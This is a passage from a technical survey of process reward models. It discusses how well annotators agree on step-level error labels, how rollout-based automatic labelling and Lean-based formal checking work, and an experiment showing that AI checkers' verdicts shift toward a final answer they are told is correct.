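The main comparison, between training on final answers and training by imitation, holds up better. Final-answer training produced about 1.6 times as many flawed traces as imitation did when both annotators had to object, and about 1.8 times as many when one objection was enough. With 200 traces per model, however, the difference under the stricter count is only about six traces.

### Whether there is an error, and where

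Labellers agree much more often on whether a trace contains an error than on which step contains it. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, six annotators independently labelled 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error, but they named the same step only 43.4% of the time. Counting a neighbouring step as a match raised this to 64.3%, though some of that increase is luck, because accepting more steps makes accidental matches more likely. None of these figures is corrected for chance agreement.

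Their main study had a similar pattern, although it compared physicists with a pair of AI models that debated each trace. In 79.3% of traces, the physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% if they had picked steps at random.

The lead author settled 42 of the 237 labels in that study, including those for 16 of the 24 flawed traces with right answers, or two-thirds. Even if the other 26 were all for traces with wrong answers, that would be less than a third of the 83 such traces. This supports the explanation that Uesato and colleagues gave. The study used much harder questions than theirs and told annotators to mark the first false claim whether or not it affected the result.

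ProcessBench shows how agreement changes with difficulty. Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each trace, then brought in one or two more if needed, until three agreed on the earliest error or agreed that there was none. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous and how often all five were needed.

| Source of the problems | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: five needed | Sound: first three agreed | Sound: five needed |
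|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Experts agreed less often on harder problems, and much less often on traces that ended up with an error label. The task partly explains the second difference, because experts who all think a trace is flawed must also choose the same step to count as agreeing.

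These figures can't show whether flawed traces with right answers caused the most disagreement, because Zheng and colleagues grouped the traces by the experts' verdict, not by the final answer. The two groupings are almost the same for GSM8K, where 200 of the 207 flawed traces had wrong answers. But about a third of the flawed traces for Omni-MATH had right answers, and the published percentages don't separate them from the rest.

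The kappa of 0.915 also looks unusually high next to the GSM8K row. If pairs of annotators agree 92% of the time, three annotators should be unanimous on at least 88% of traces. The doctoral-level experts were unanimous on only 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K traces, even though nearly all of these had wrong answers. The comparison is loose because the traces came from different models and the labelling rules differed. Still, annotators can disagree about which step contains the error even when a grade-school problem has a wrong answer.

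### Studies with very high and moderate agreement

Tyen and colleagues report the highest agreement. At least three people without special expertise labelled each trace in four of the BIG-Bench Mistake tasks. Alpha was 0.979 for word sorting, 0.984 for multistep arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects.

The researchers chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous, and 85% of the traces had wrong answers. Both facts favour agreement. But traces with right answers don't always lead to disputes, as the logical deduction task shows. Of its 300 traces, 294 contained a mistake and only 255 had a wrong answer, so at least 39 of the 45 right-answer traces were flawed. The task's alpha was 0.996, which leaves almost no room for disagreement about them. If the researchers calculated alpha on whole traces, pairs of annotators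 must have agreed on at least 97% of the right-answer traces, even if all the task's disagreements were about those traces.

Labellers can consistently label traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning when each step is short, they can check it mechanically and the instructions leave them little to decide. Their labels can still be wrong, because labellers can agree perfectly on a rule that is too strict, or on one that excuses every mistake that doesn't change the answer. Word sorting has an alpha of 0.979, but in the trace that leaves "hypochlorite" out of one step, the marked step arguably contains no error under any of the usual rules.

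Agreement is much lower for general-knowledge questions. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset built from models' answers to questions on subjects such as sport, history and rough numerical estimates. Five annotators judged each answer. To make the work easier, the researchers split it into two tasks. In one, annotators judged whether a step followed from earlier steps, assuming that any outside facts were true, and in the other they compared factual claims with passages from Wikipedia.

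For example, a trace might give wrong population figures for Texas and California and conclude that Texas has more people. The conclusion counts as logically correct if it follows from those figures. Even with logic and facts labelled separately, three pilot rounds and a written justification for every label, alpha was 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for the factual claims.

In the main part of REVEAL, 85% of logical steps counted as correct. With labels in that proportion, an alpha of 0.46 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 86%, which is almost the same as, and no more reassuring than, the 87% for right-answer traces in the DeepMind evaluation.

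Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the traces as indecisive because, for at least one step, fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label. Longer traces had more chances to include such a step, and the indecisive traces averaged 5.1 steps, compared with 3.4 for the rest. A three-to-two split between correct and incorrect did not make a trace indecisive, so the 18% leaves out many ordinary disputes.

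The agreement figures for AudioProcessBench cover only easy cases. Zhao and colleagues had two AI models label every trace, then sampled 200 traces on which the models agreed on every label and had two people check them. The two people agreed more than 95% of the time on which steps were wrong and more than 85% of the time on the type of error. Both were members of the research team and could see the correct answer. Pairs of reviewers also labelled the traces on which the models had disagreed. The figures exclude those traces, although agreement there would have been more informative.

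The next table compares the studies by the question that the labellers answered.

| Study | Question | Agreement | Traces and labels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training | Which step contains the first major mistake? | 92%, kappa 0.915 | After removal of four annotators |
| Uesato and colleagues, evaluation | Is the whole trace sound? | 87%, kappa 0.34 | Right answers only |
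| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Is there an error? | 85.9% | 18 traces |
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Which step contains the first error? | 43.4% | 18 traces |
| Zheng and colleagues | Which step contains the earliest error, if any? | First three unanimous on 47.8% to 95.9% | Traces on which three of up to five experts agreed |
| Tyen and colleagues | Which step contains the first mistake, if any? | Alpha 0.979 to 0.998 | Simple tasks, 85% wrong answers |
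| Jacovi and colleagues | Does this step follow logically? | Alpha 0.46 | General-knowledge questions |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which steps are wrong? | Over 95% | Traces on which two models agreed completely |

### Disagreement over facts, location and materiality

Labellers sometimes give different labels because they disagree about a fact, such as whether an equation is true or whether a recording contains a bark. Checking can usually settle this. Sometimes they agree that a trace is wrong but mark different steps. In the trace about the leaking boat, one labeller might choose "0.2 litres for every 10 feet" and another the later line with 1.6 litres.

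Two labellers can see the same mistake in the same place and disagree about whether it counts. Both might notice that 15/(1/15) is not 90, but one might pass the step because the solver obviously meant 1/6 instead of 1/15. Checking the arithmetic won't resolve this, because they disagree about whether the mistake is material.

In most datasets, a labeller who noticed a mistake but decided it didn't count records the same "correct" as one who never noticed it. The kappa of 0.34 therefore doesn't show whether the annotators were careless or had different standards. The arithmetic in GSM8K is easy, so two annotators who had both looked closely at an equation should rarely have disagreed about whether it was true. But at least one annotator marked a blank line as an error, so part of the disagreement was probably noise.

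Jacovi and colleagues recorded what made each step difficult when their annotators disagreed, sometimes giving several reasons. Of 52 disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% an unclear reference, 29% an invalid inference in an earlier step and 23% the step's relevance. Disputes about relevance are the closest to disputes about materiality, because irrelevant steps don't count against a trace in REVEAL. Of 199 disputed steps involving factual claims, 24% involved the definitions of the labels. The researchers thought clearer instructions would have prevented some of these disagreements.

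In the physics pilot, labellers disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a solver tries an approach and drops it. Whether a mistake in an abandoned attempt should count depends mainly on whether it is material. Yeadon and colleagues wrote a rule for these cases. Adding more labellers would only have measured the disagreement more precisely.

Labellers can record a mistake separately from the reason for excusing it. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI coding agents, whose work often contains steps that look wasteful but may be justified. Running the same test twice, for instance, could be a defect or a sensible check after a change. Two annotators reviewed each of 200 runs, with a third to settle disputes. They noted the evidence for each possible defect and any reason for not counting it. With step labels, the same method would show whether a labeller had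 missed the jellyfish equation or had seen it and chosen not to count it.

### How screening changes the figure

Researchers usually test labellers before hiring them, which affects how to interpret their later agreement. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates, and only 21 passed. Their test used only clear mistakes, so it did nothing to make those 21 agree about minor ones.

For the second phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues gave each labeller 30 test questions and accepted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each round of labelling, removed labellers whose quality had slipped too far, and used common mistakes to prepare training material.

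These checks measure how often each labeller agrees with the researchers, which doesn't show how often labellers agree with each other. Two people who each match the researchers on 75% of yes-or-no questions might agree with each other on as few as half of them, if their mistakes fall on different questions. The test was also more forgiving than ordinary labelling, because the researchers marked in advance which steps it was "reasonable to label as incorrect".

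Removing labellers because they disagree with the others is riskier. A labeller who follows a strict rule exactly will look unreliable if everyone else excuses small slips, and removing that person will raise kappa but make the labels worse. Uesato and colleagues checked the disputed cases by hand and found that the annotators they removed had typically been wrong. Without such a check, a rise in agreement after a removal is weak evidence that the labels have improved.

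### What adjudication and discarding do

When labellers disagree, someone has to decide which label to keep. Tyen and colleagues took the majority label. Uesato and colleagues resolved disagreements themselves for the traces used to validate their PRM. In the physics study, the lead author chose the final labels without seeing whether each proposed label came from a person or a model, which guards against favouring either. Adjudication can correct mistakes, but when the question is whether an error is material, it mostly replaces several people's standards with one person's. The lead author's judgement determined most of the physics study's labels on flawed traces that reached the right answer.

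*LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, has annotators discuss their disagreements. Three annotators label each trace and explain any error they find. If they disagree, each sees the others' labels and explanations and can accept them or argue back. In a second round, they read the replies and decide whether to change their own labels. *LSR-Ben* discards the trace if all three still disagree.

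Discussion is a good way to fix oversights, since an annotator who missed a false equation only needs someone to point it out. But annotators may also give way because they are outnumbered or tired of arguing. The published agreement appears to describe the labels after discussion, so it doesn't measure how often people reach the same judgement independently. All three annotators agreed on between 72.0% and 92.1% of traces, depending on the subject. *LSR-Ben* reports 76.4% overall, although the nine subjects are almost equal in size and their figures average about 81%.

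Discarding disputed traces has the largest effect on measured agreement. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their traces, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed. The percentages in the ProcessBench table cover only the remaining traces, on which the first three experts were unanimous about 66% of the time. Including the discarded traces lowers that to roughly 46%, so the first three experts probably disagreed on more than half of all the traces. *LSR-Ben* discarded only about 15%, but its annotators had two chances to change their minds, so the lower rate doesn't mean that its traces were easier to label.

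A benchmark needs reliable labels, so it is reasonable to leave out traces that experts can't settle, but doing so can change the finding. If Uesato and colleagues had dropped every right-answer trace on which their two annotators disagreed, agreement would have risen to 100%. The rate of flawed reasoning would have fallen from 19.8% to 10.4% for the model trained on final answers, from 11.4% to 5.5% for the model trained by imitation, and from 3.4% to zero for their best model.

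The discarded traces are probably not a random sample. If labellers disagree most often about traces that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer, discarding the disputed traces removes many of the cases that would show how a PRM handles such mistakes. A PRM could then score well on the benchmark without having learned any consistent rule about them.

### What to report

The most useful figure is agreement between labellers who worked independently, measured before anyone discussed, adjudicated or discarded a case. Researchers can also report agreement on the final dataset, as long as they say how many labellers and traces they removed to produce it. They should report agreement with an answer key separately, because it measures whether labellers match the key rather than each other.

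Traces with right answers and traces with wrong answers need separate agreement figures. In a dataset that consists mostly of wrong answers, like the second phase of PRM800K, a combined figure would mainly measure whether labellers can find clear mistakes. It would be little guide to agreement on traces with right answers, where step labels add most to a check of the final answer. Agreement also depends on difficulty, so a figure for grade-school problems shouldn't be used for Olympiad problems.

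Kappa or alpha alone is not enough, because both depend on how common errors are. For two labellers and a yes-or-no question, researchers can also report how many traces both flagged, how many each flagged alone and how many neither flagged. Readers can then calculate raw agreement and kappa, and see how often a second labeller confirmed an error that the first had found. For first-error labels, researchers should also report how often labellers agreed that an error existed and, when they agreed, how often they chose the same step.

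Measuring whether labellers agree on which errors count requires a change to the labelling form. Labellers would first note every false or unsupported claim they find, then say whether each one counts under the rule and why. Researchers could calculate agreement on whether an error counts using only the errors that both labellers noted. If that agreement is low, the rule needs another example or a clearer definition. If labellers often note different errors, they need more time or more expertise.

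The disputed traces are worth publishing with all their original labels, as Jacovi and colleagues did with their indecisive cases. Anyone who prefers a stricter or more lenient rule can then see how much the results would change.

Finally, the sample has to contain enough flawed traces. At the rate implied by the DeepMind evaluation, each annotator would flag about 22 of 200 right-answer traces, but only about nine would be flagged by both, so a handful of different decisions would change kappa considerably. Researchers can get a steadier estimate by having two people label more right-answer traces, particularly for harder problems, where more traces contain errors.

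## Labelling steps automatically by whether the right answer is still reached

Having people read every step is slow and expensive, and even experts often disagree about which step is wrong. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by researchers at Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere, instead labelled each step automatically by having a model continue the solution from that step several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. The method needs only problems with reference answers, so a team can label hundreds of thousands of solutions without reading them.

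### How rollout labels work

To label step *t*, the program cuts the trace off after that step and has a model, the completer, write *N* continuations from there. These continuations are rollouts. If *c*ₜ of them end in the reference answer, the estimated chance of success after step *t* is

*v*ₜ = *c*ₜ / *N*.

Researchers turn this estimate into a label in three main ways:

- A soft label is *v*ₜ itself.
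- A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 if none does.
- A progress label compares the chance of success after the step with the chance before it, using either the difference *v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁ or the ratio *v*ₜ / *v*ₜ₋₁. For the first step, *v*₀ is the success rate when the completer starts from the problem alone.

*Math-Shepherd* sampled eight rollouts per step and trained its PRM on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions. To check the method, the researchers labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched 86% of the hand labels. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which the researchers attributed to incorrect steps being labelled "correct".

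A short calculation shows why this happens. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If the completer recovers from a false step only 5% of the time, that step has a 19% chance of getting the hard label "correct" with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Sampling more rollouts therefore makes the hard label less strict, even though it makes the soft label more precise.

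### A false step that passes and a true step that struggles

These examples use invented numbers. In the earlier trace, step 5 gives Briana's speed as 0.625 when it should be 1.6. Suppose all eight rollouts started before this step reach the right answer, and six of eight started after it still do because the completer corrects the error. In a second case, the first step of a solution to an Olympiad problem is true and useful but leaves most of the work to do. One rollout in eight reaches the right answer, whether started before or after that step.

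| | False step, running trace | True step, Olympiad problem |
|---|---|---|
| Successes before the step | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Successes after the step | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Soft label | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Hard label | Correct | Correct |
| "Correct" if at least half succeed | Correct | Incorrect |
| Difference | −0.25 | 0 |
| Ratio, "correct" if at least 0.8 | 0.75, incorrect | 1, correct |

The false step's soft label is six times as high as the true step's, but both steps get the same hard label. But for chance, the true step's hard label could have been different. If each rollout from that step really has a one in eight chance of success, all eight will fail about 34% of the time, and the step will then be labelled "incorrect".

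Only the ratio labels both steps correctly, and the margin is narrow. If seven rollouts had succeeded before the false step instead of eight, the ratio would have been 6/7, or 0.86, and the step would have passed.

### The answer test, measured with a particular model

Rollout labels apply the answer test by measurement, but more leniently, because the completer is free to correct a mistake. A person applying the test to an unfinished trace asks whether the solver could still succeed with the mistake left in place. Some mistakes don't even need correcting. After the jellyfish line, 15/(1/15) = 90, a rollout only has to copy the 90 to reach the right answer.

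Automatic labels can also be stricter. A true statement never puts the right answer out of reach, but a weak completer may fail to get there from it. The label therefore depends on the completer as well as the step. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models of similar size on the same data and had each produce hard labels for the same 1,000 solutions. The labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its labels were markedly worse when the completer had not trained on the questions it was completing.

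A larger completer doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K. Each completer's labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps, and the smallest completer, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched slightly more often than the largest, with 32 billion. A stronger completer reaches the right answer from more of the correct steps, but also from more of the incorrect ones.

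Recovery is especially common in newer models, which often check and revise their own work. The same paper therefore uses a second model to discount any successful rollout that explicitly corrects the step being labelled. This raised agreement with the human labels for every completer, in the best case from 61% to 71%. But a rollout still counts as a success if it ignores a false line without saying so, or copies a right number from it.

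The researchers then trained a PRM in several rounds, replacing a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two differed widely. This second stage is riskier, because a PRM that has learned to accept a certain kind of error could relabel other examples of it as correct. Even so, the stage improved results on ProcessBench, where the usual score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of flawed traces in which the PRM finds the first error and the share of sound traces it accepts. The average score rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second.

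Rollouts also take a lot of computing time for long traces. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 A100 GPU-hours to label roughly a million steps. They trained one PRM on these labels and another on a model judge's labels for the same solutions, then used each to choose among 64 solutions per problem. The PRM trained on rollout labels chose a right answer for 76.0% of 500 MATH problems, and the one trained on the judge's labels did so for 78.6%. When a different model wrote the solutions, the figures fell to 43.6% and 51.8%, a larger drop for the PRM trained on rollout labels.

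### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

The most informative comparison of labelling methods is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, taking one set of hard labels from eight rollouts per step and the other from a 72-billion-parameter model that judged each step directly. They also trained PRMs on the human labels in PRM800K and on the public Math-Shepherd data.

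They tested each PRM on choosing the best of eight solutions, scored by the final answer, and on finding errors in ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
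| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests, with rollout labels best for picking right answers and worst for finding errors. However, the differences on the first test are small, and none of the four PRMs beat taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time.

Only the two middle rows compare labels for the same solutions. The human labels could have done better partly because a different model wrote PRM800K's solutions. But PRM800K was also the smallest dataset and covered only MATH problems, and the PRM trained on it still did best on the Olympiad-level sets.

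The PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts did much better on easy problems than on hard ones. It had the highest score of the four on grade-school problems, at 74.0, but on OlympiadBench problems it accepted only 41.3% of the sound traces, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. We would expect this if completers often fail to reach the right answer from correct steps in hard problems. Strictness alone doesn't explain the result, because the PRM also found only 12.7% of the errors, compared with 24.7% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 35.7% for the one trained on human labels.

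Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the 521 traces in ProcessBench that reach the right answer despite an error. Going by their percentages, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 19 of them, and one built on the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained on PRM800K located it in 174. The two PRMs were trained on different solutions as well as different labels, but a gap this large is strong evidence that PRMs trained on rollout labels fail to flag mistakes that don't affect the answer.

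How step scores should be combined also depends on the labels. Multiplying them makes sense when each score is the probability that one step is correct. But a PRM trained on rollouts estimates, at every step, the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. If that chance stays at 0.5 for five steps, the product is about 0.03, even though no step has made success less likely. Zhang and colleagues found that for these PRMs the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum, while the reverse held for PRMs trained on labels from people or a model judge. They noted that scoring a trace by its last step departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

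### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge placed the first error at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they released was trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and located the error in 290 of the 521 flawed traces that reached the right answer.

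That result is surprising because the filter discards most of the cases in which the answer test and the argument test disagree. If a step is false but at least one rollout recovers from it, the hard label is "correct" and a careful judge's label is "incorrect", so the filter removes the solution from the training set. The PRM must have learned to recognise many false steps from traces where the same kinds of mistake did lead to a wrong answer. It still missed 231 of the 521, and a mistake that completers nearly always recover from would seldom be labelled "incorrect" in its training data.

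Agreement between two labelling methods is reassuring only if the second doesn't also depend on the final answer. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, trained a PRM for questions about images on 100,000 examples with rollout labels and 100,000 with labels from GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated each step "good", "neutral" or "bad", where "neutral" meant relevant but with minor flaws or gaps. A neutral step counted as correct if the trace's final answer was right and incorrect otherwise, so the same minor flaw could get either label.

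### Thresholds on progress

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, tried to improve the rollout label after observing that many steps with some successful rollouts were still wrong. They also wanted a positive label to mean that a step was helpful as well as correct. They therefore called a step correct if the ratio *v*ₜ / *v*ₜ₋₁ was at least 0.8. They drew more rollouts for harder problems, up to 128 per step, to reduce sampling noise.

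With this threshold of 0.8, their PRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for ordinary hard labels. A threshold of 0.5 gave 73.5, and a threshold of 1, which requires that a step never lower the measured chance of success, gave 72.3. The threshold of 1 probably did worse because a sound step often leaves the true chance unchanged, and sampling noise alone then pushes the measured ratio below 1 about half the time. Most of the gain at 0.8 came from grade-school problems, and ordinary hard labels did slightly better on OlympiadBench.

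Zhang and colleagues found that raising the threshold made results worse, but they applied it to *v*ₜ itself rather than to a ratio. An absolute threshold penalises even correct steps in a hard problem, because the chance of success is low throughout. A ratio compares the chance of success after a step with the chance before it, which largely removes the problem's difficulty from the label.

The method has since spread beyond mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it in training models to write tests that reveal bugs in programs. A rollout succeeds if running the finished test exposes the bug and the test predicts the correct output. They drew eight rollouts per step, set the ratio threshold at 0.9 and kept only solutions on which a model judge agreed with every label. That threshold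 is strict for so few rollouts. If all eight succeed before a step, a single failure after it lowers the ratio to 0.875, and the step is labelled "incorrect".

A ratio still measures the completer's success rather than whether the step is correct. If the completer repairs a false step as easily as it would have written the correct one, the ratio stays close to 1 and the step passes at any of the usual thresholds. A true step may fail if it leads the completer to a harder solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also had a model judge check every step and discarded the data where the two labels conflicted, about 51% of the total, so their final labels did not depend on the ratio alone.

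### The case for measuring the chance of success

Some researchers reject the idea that a step's score should measure correctness. In *Rewarding Progress*, a study from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue from the score's purpose, which in their work is to help a model find right answers. A model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution, and a score that penalises those steps could steer it away from answers it would otherwise have found.

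They argue that the most useful quantity is progress, which researchers in reinforcement learning call the advantage of a step:

*A*ₜ = *v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁.

In one of the paper's examples, a search has two partial solutions and can keep only two continuations. The best-looking continuation of the first solution lowers its chance of success by 0.05, while a continuation of the second raises its chance by 0.20. If the search ranks continuations only by their chance of success, it keeps the one that lowered the chance, because the first solution started from a stronger position, and drops the second solution entirely. Adding progress (the change in the chance of success) to the score can keep the second solution in the search.

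Setlur and colleagues call the completer the prover, and choosing it is part of the design. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere, so for either one the chance of success is about the same after a good step, a bad step or a step that only restates the question. Using the model being trained as its own prover adds nothing, because the resulting update is the same as in ordinary training on final answers. The best provers differ enough from the model being trained to separate its good steps from its bad ones, and some are weaker than that model.

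Searching with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to rank finished solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, training with them raised accuracy by more than 6% and took about a fifth or a sixth as many samples as training with an ORM. Accuracy in these experiments meant reaching the right final answer, which is a fair test because the method is meant to find right answers.

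This is a good defence of the quantity. If a search program discards the reasoning and keeps only the answer, there is no reason to make it avoid a false step from which the model usually recovers. But this doesn't justify calling the quantity "correctness". The same step would score differently with a different prover, and Setlur and colleagues can choose whichever prover makes the search work best. That is reasonable when tuning a search, but whether 4/2.5 equals 0.625 can't depend on the prover.

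Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. They argue that a model that predicts future success is a value model, while a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, and that training a PRM on rollouts mixes the two. *Math-Shepherd* explicitly defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and its two training labels stood for "has potential" and "no potential". But it also described the result as a correctness score, and many later datasets kept both the method and that name.

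The name matters when people read the score as a judgement of the reasoning. A teacher who uses a PRM to mark a student's working, or an engineer who uses one to decide whether a model's explanation is sound, would take a high score to mean that the step is right. If the PRM was trained on rollout labels, a high score means that a particular model could probably still reach the right answer from that step.

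### Checking steps formally

Formal checking, by contrast, passes a step only if a computer can verify it from the steps before it, regardless of whether a solver could still reach the right answer from there. This suits proofs, where rollouts are uninformative because the problem states the conclusion in advance. Every attempt can end with that conclusion, whether or not the argument supports it.

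The method is simplest when the model writes its proof in a formal language from the start. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) has Lean validate each tactic, a command that carries out part of a formal proof, and uses the results as step rewards in training. This requires no estimation and no reference answer.

Each step of a proof in ordinary prose has to be translated before a proof checker such as Lean can test it. For LeanPRM, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had the model that wrote the proof translate it without seeing whether Lean accepted the result. Otherwise the model would fix its mistakes or give up, and the dataset would lose the natural errors it is meant to contain. The drawback of withholding Lean's results is that a sound step fails whenever the model translates it badly.

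The researchers measured how often this happened by having another model read 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It found an error in only one of the 52 that the pipeline labelled correct, but found none in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A pass in Lean was therefore much more reliable than a failure. For easy problems, hard rollout labels tend to be less reliable when they mark a step correct, because a capable completer can recover from many false steps.

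Many of the false alarms came from the use of Lean. A model might apply a lemma whose formal conditions didn't quite hold, or rely on Lean's automatic tools to finish an argument they couldn't handle. In four such classes of failure, the auditing model rated between 23 and 28 of every 30 steps as sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure was of this kind, just over a third of the incorrect proofs.

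Some of the steps that the pipeline had classed as mathematical failures were sound. The auditing model accepted 13 of 30 supposedly invalid inequality bounds, the same proportion as for unjustified assumptions. The sample was small, and the single model that judged it may have been too lenient. Even so, a PRM trained on these labels probably learns to reject some arguments that a mathematician would accept.

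Passing Lean is also limited evidence that a written step is correct, because Lean checks the formal step and not the sentence beside it. The pipeline relies on a model to confirm that the two match. The researchers found that one proof in the "correct" training data used a placeholder, which Lean accepts in place of a missing argument.

Lean also marks a step incorrect whether its mistake is easy to fix or the whole approach is hopeless. In one LeanPRM example, the solver tries to prove an inequality using an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Lean rejects the identity, and the proof as written depends on it, so the step counts as incorrect. However, a completer might well have corrected the coefficient and carried on.

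## Testing whether step labels follow the answer

Rollout labels depend on the reference answer by design, but labels from people and model judges are supposed to depend on the reasoning. Researchers can test whether they do by keeping a trace the same, varying what the judge knows about the answer and checking whether the label changes. Yeadon and colleagues ran this experiment on their physics traces, using AI models as the judges.

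### Checking traces with and without the answer

Three models each answered the same 79 questions, which gave 237 traces. Of these, 130 had a right answer and sound reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer and at least one error, and 24 had a right answer but flawed reasoning. Eight AI checkers, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, read each trace and reported the first false step, if there was one.

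In one condition the checkers saw no reference answer. In another they saw the reference answer with a warning that it might be wrong. In a third they saw it described as "known correct", with a note that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain an earlier false step. The researchers had already corrected the defective reference answers to 14 of the 79 questions.

They scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces that a checker flags (its recall) and the share of sound traces that it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. The checkers averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with an unverified answer and 0.796 with a certified one, which looks like a large improvement in checking reasoning.

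But a conclusion-only program, which flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the reference answer, does better still. It catches all 83 wrong-answer traces, misses all 24 right-answer flawed traces and passes all 130 sound ones. Its recall is 83/107, or 0.776, so its balanced accuracy is

(0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888.

This program can't name a faulty step. A checker could easily reach 0.796 in the same way, without reading any of the reasoning.

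The results by trace type suggest that much of the improvement came from comparing answers. Certification raised recall on wrong-answer traces by 29.9 percentage points, from about 65% to about 95%. On flawed traces with right answers, recall fell from about 52% to about 44%, a change of −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). The true effect on these traces could be a substantial fall or a small rise, but a gain like the one on wrong-answer traces is very unlikely.

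Certification also hid differences in ability. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, barely better than guessing, while Fable 5 scored 0.844. With a certified answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer traces and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%, so a test on those traces alone would make them look almost equally good.

Among traces with right answers, balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597. The checkers passed more of both the sound and the flawed traces.

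Knowing the answer helped the checkers locate errors, though less than it helped them flag a trace at all. They named the exact first false step in 26.1% of flawed traces without the answer and 37.9% with a certified one, and the improvement remained after correcting for lucky guesses. But the share of flawed traces in which they placed the flag after the first error also rose, from 20.9% to 34.7%. Under first-error labelling, a late flag means that a false step is labelled "correct".

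Yeadon and colleagues also tried revealing the certified answer only after a checker had given its verdict. This produced the best location score, 41.8%. Of the traces they had initially passed, the checkers then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of the flawed ones with right answers.

The checkers also withdrew some flags. In control runs, they reconsidered without seeing the answer, which showed how often they would withdraw flags anyway. Compared with these runs, revealing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41.4 points on sound traces, where withdrawing was right, and by 18.9 points on flawed traces that reached the right answer, where it was wrong. The wrong withdrawals are a good reason to keep the first label as well as the revised one.

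### Swapping the answer on an unchanged trace

Wrong-answer traces may simply contain more obvious mistakes than flawed traces that reach the right answer, so the researchers ran a second test that kept each trace the same and changed only the certified answer. They told the checkers that the wrong answer in each of 82 wrong-answer traces was known to be correct.

For example, suppose a solver makes a sign error and answers −4 when the correct answer is 4. A checker reads the trace once with 4 as the certified answer and once with −4. The sign error is in the trace both times, so a checker that judged only the reasoning would flag it in both readings.

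Seven of the eight checkers took part. Certifying the wrong answer as correct cut the share of traces they flagged by an average of 65.9 percentage points (confidence interval 60.2 to 71.1). That share was also 38.9 points lower than when they had no reference answer.

In 177 cases, a checker named the exact first error when it had no reference answer. The checkers passed the trace in only two of these cases when the true answer was certified, but in 98 (55.4%) when the trace's own wrong answer was certified.

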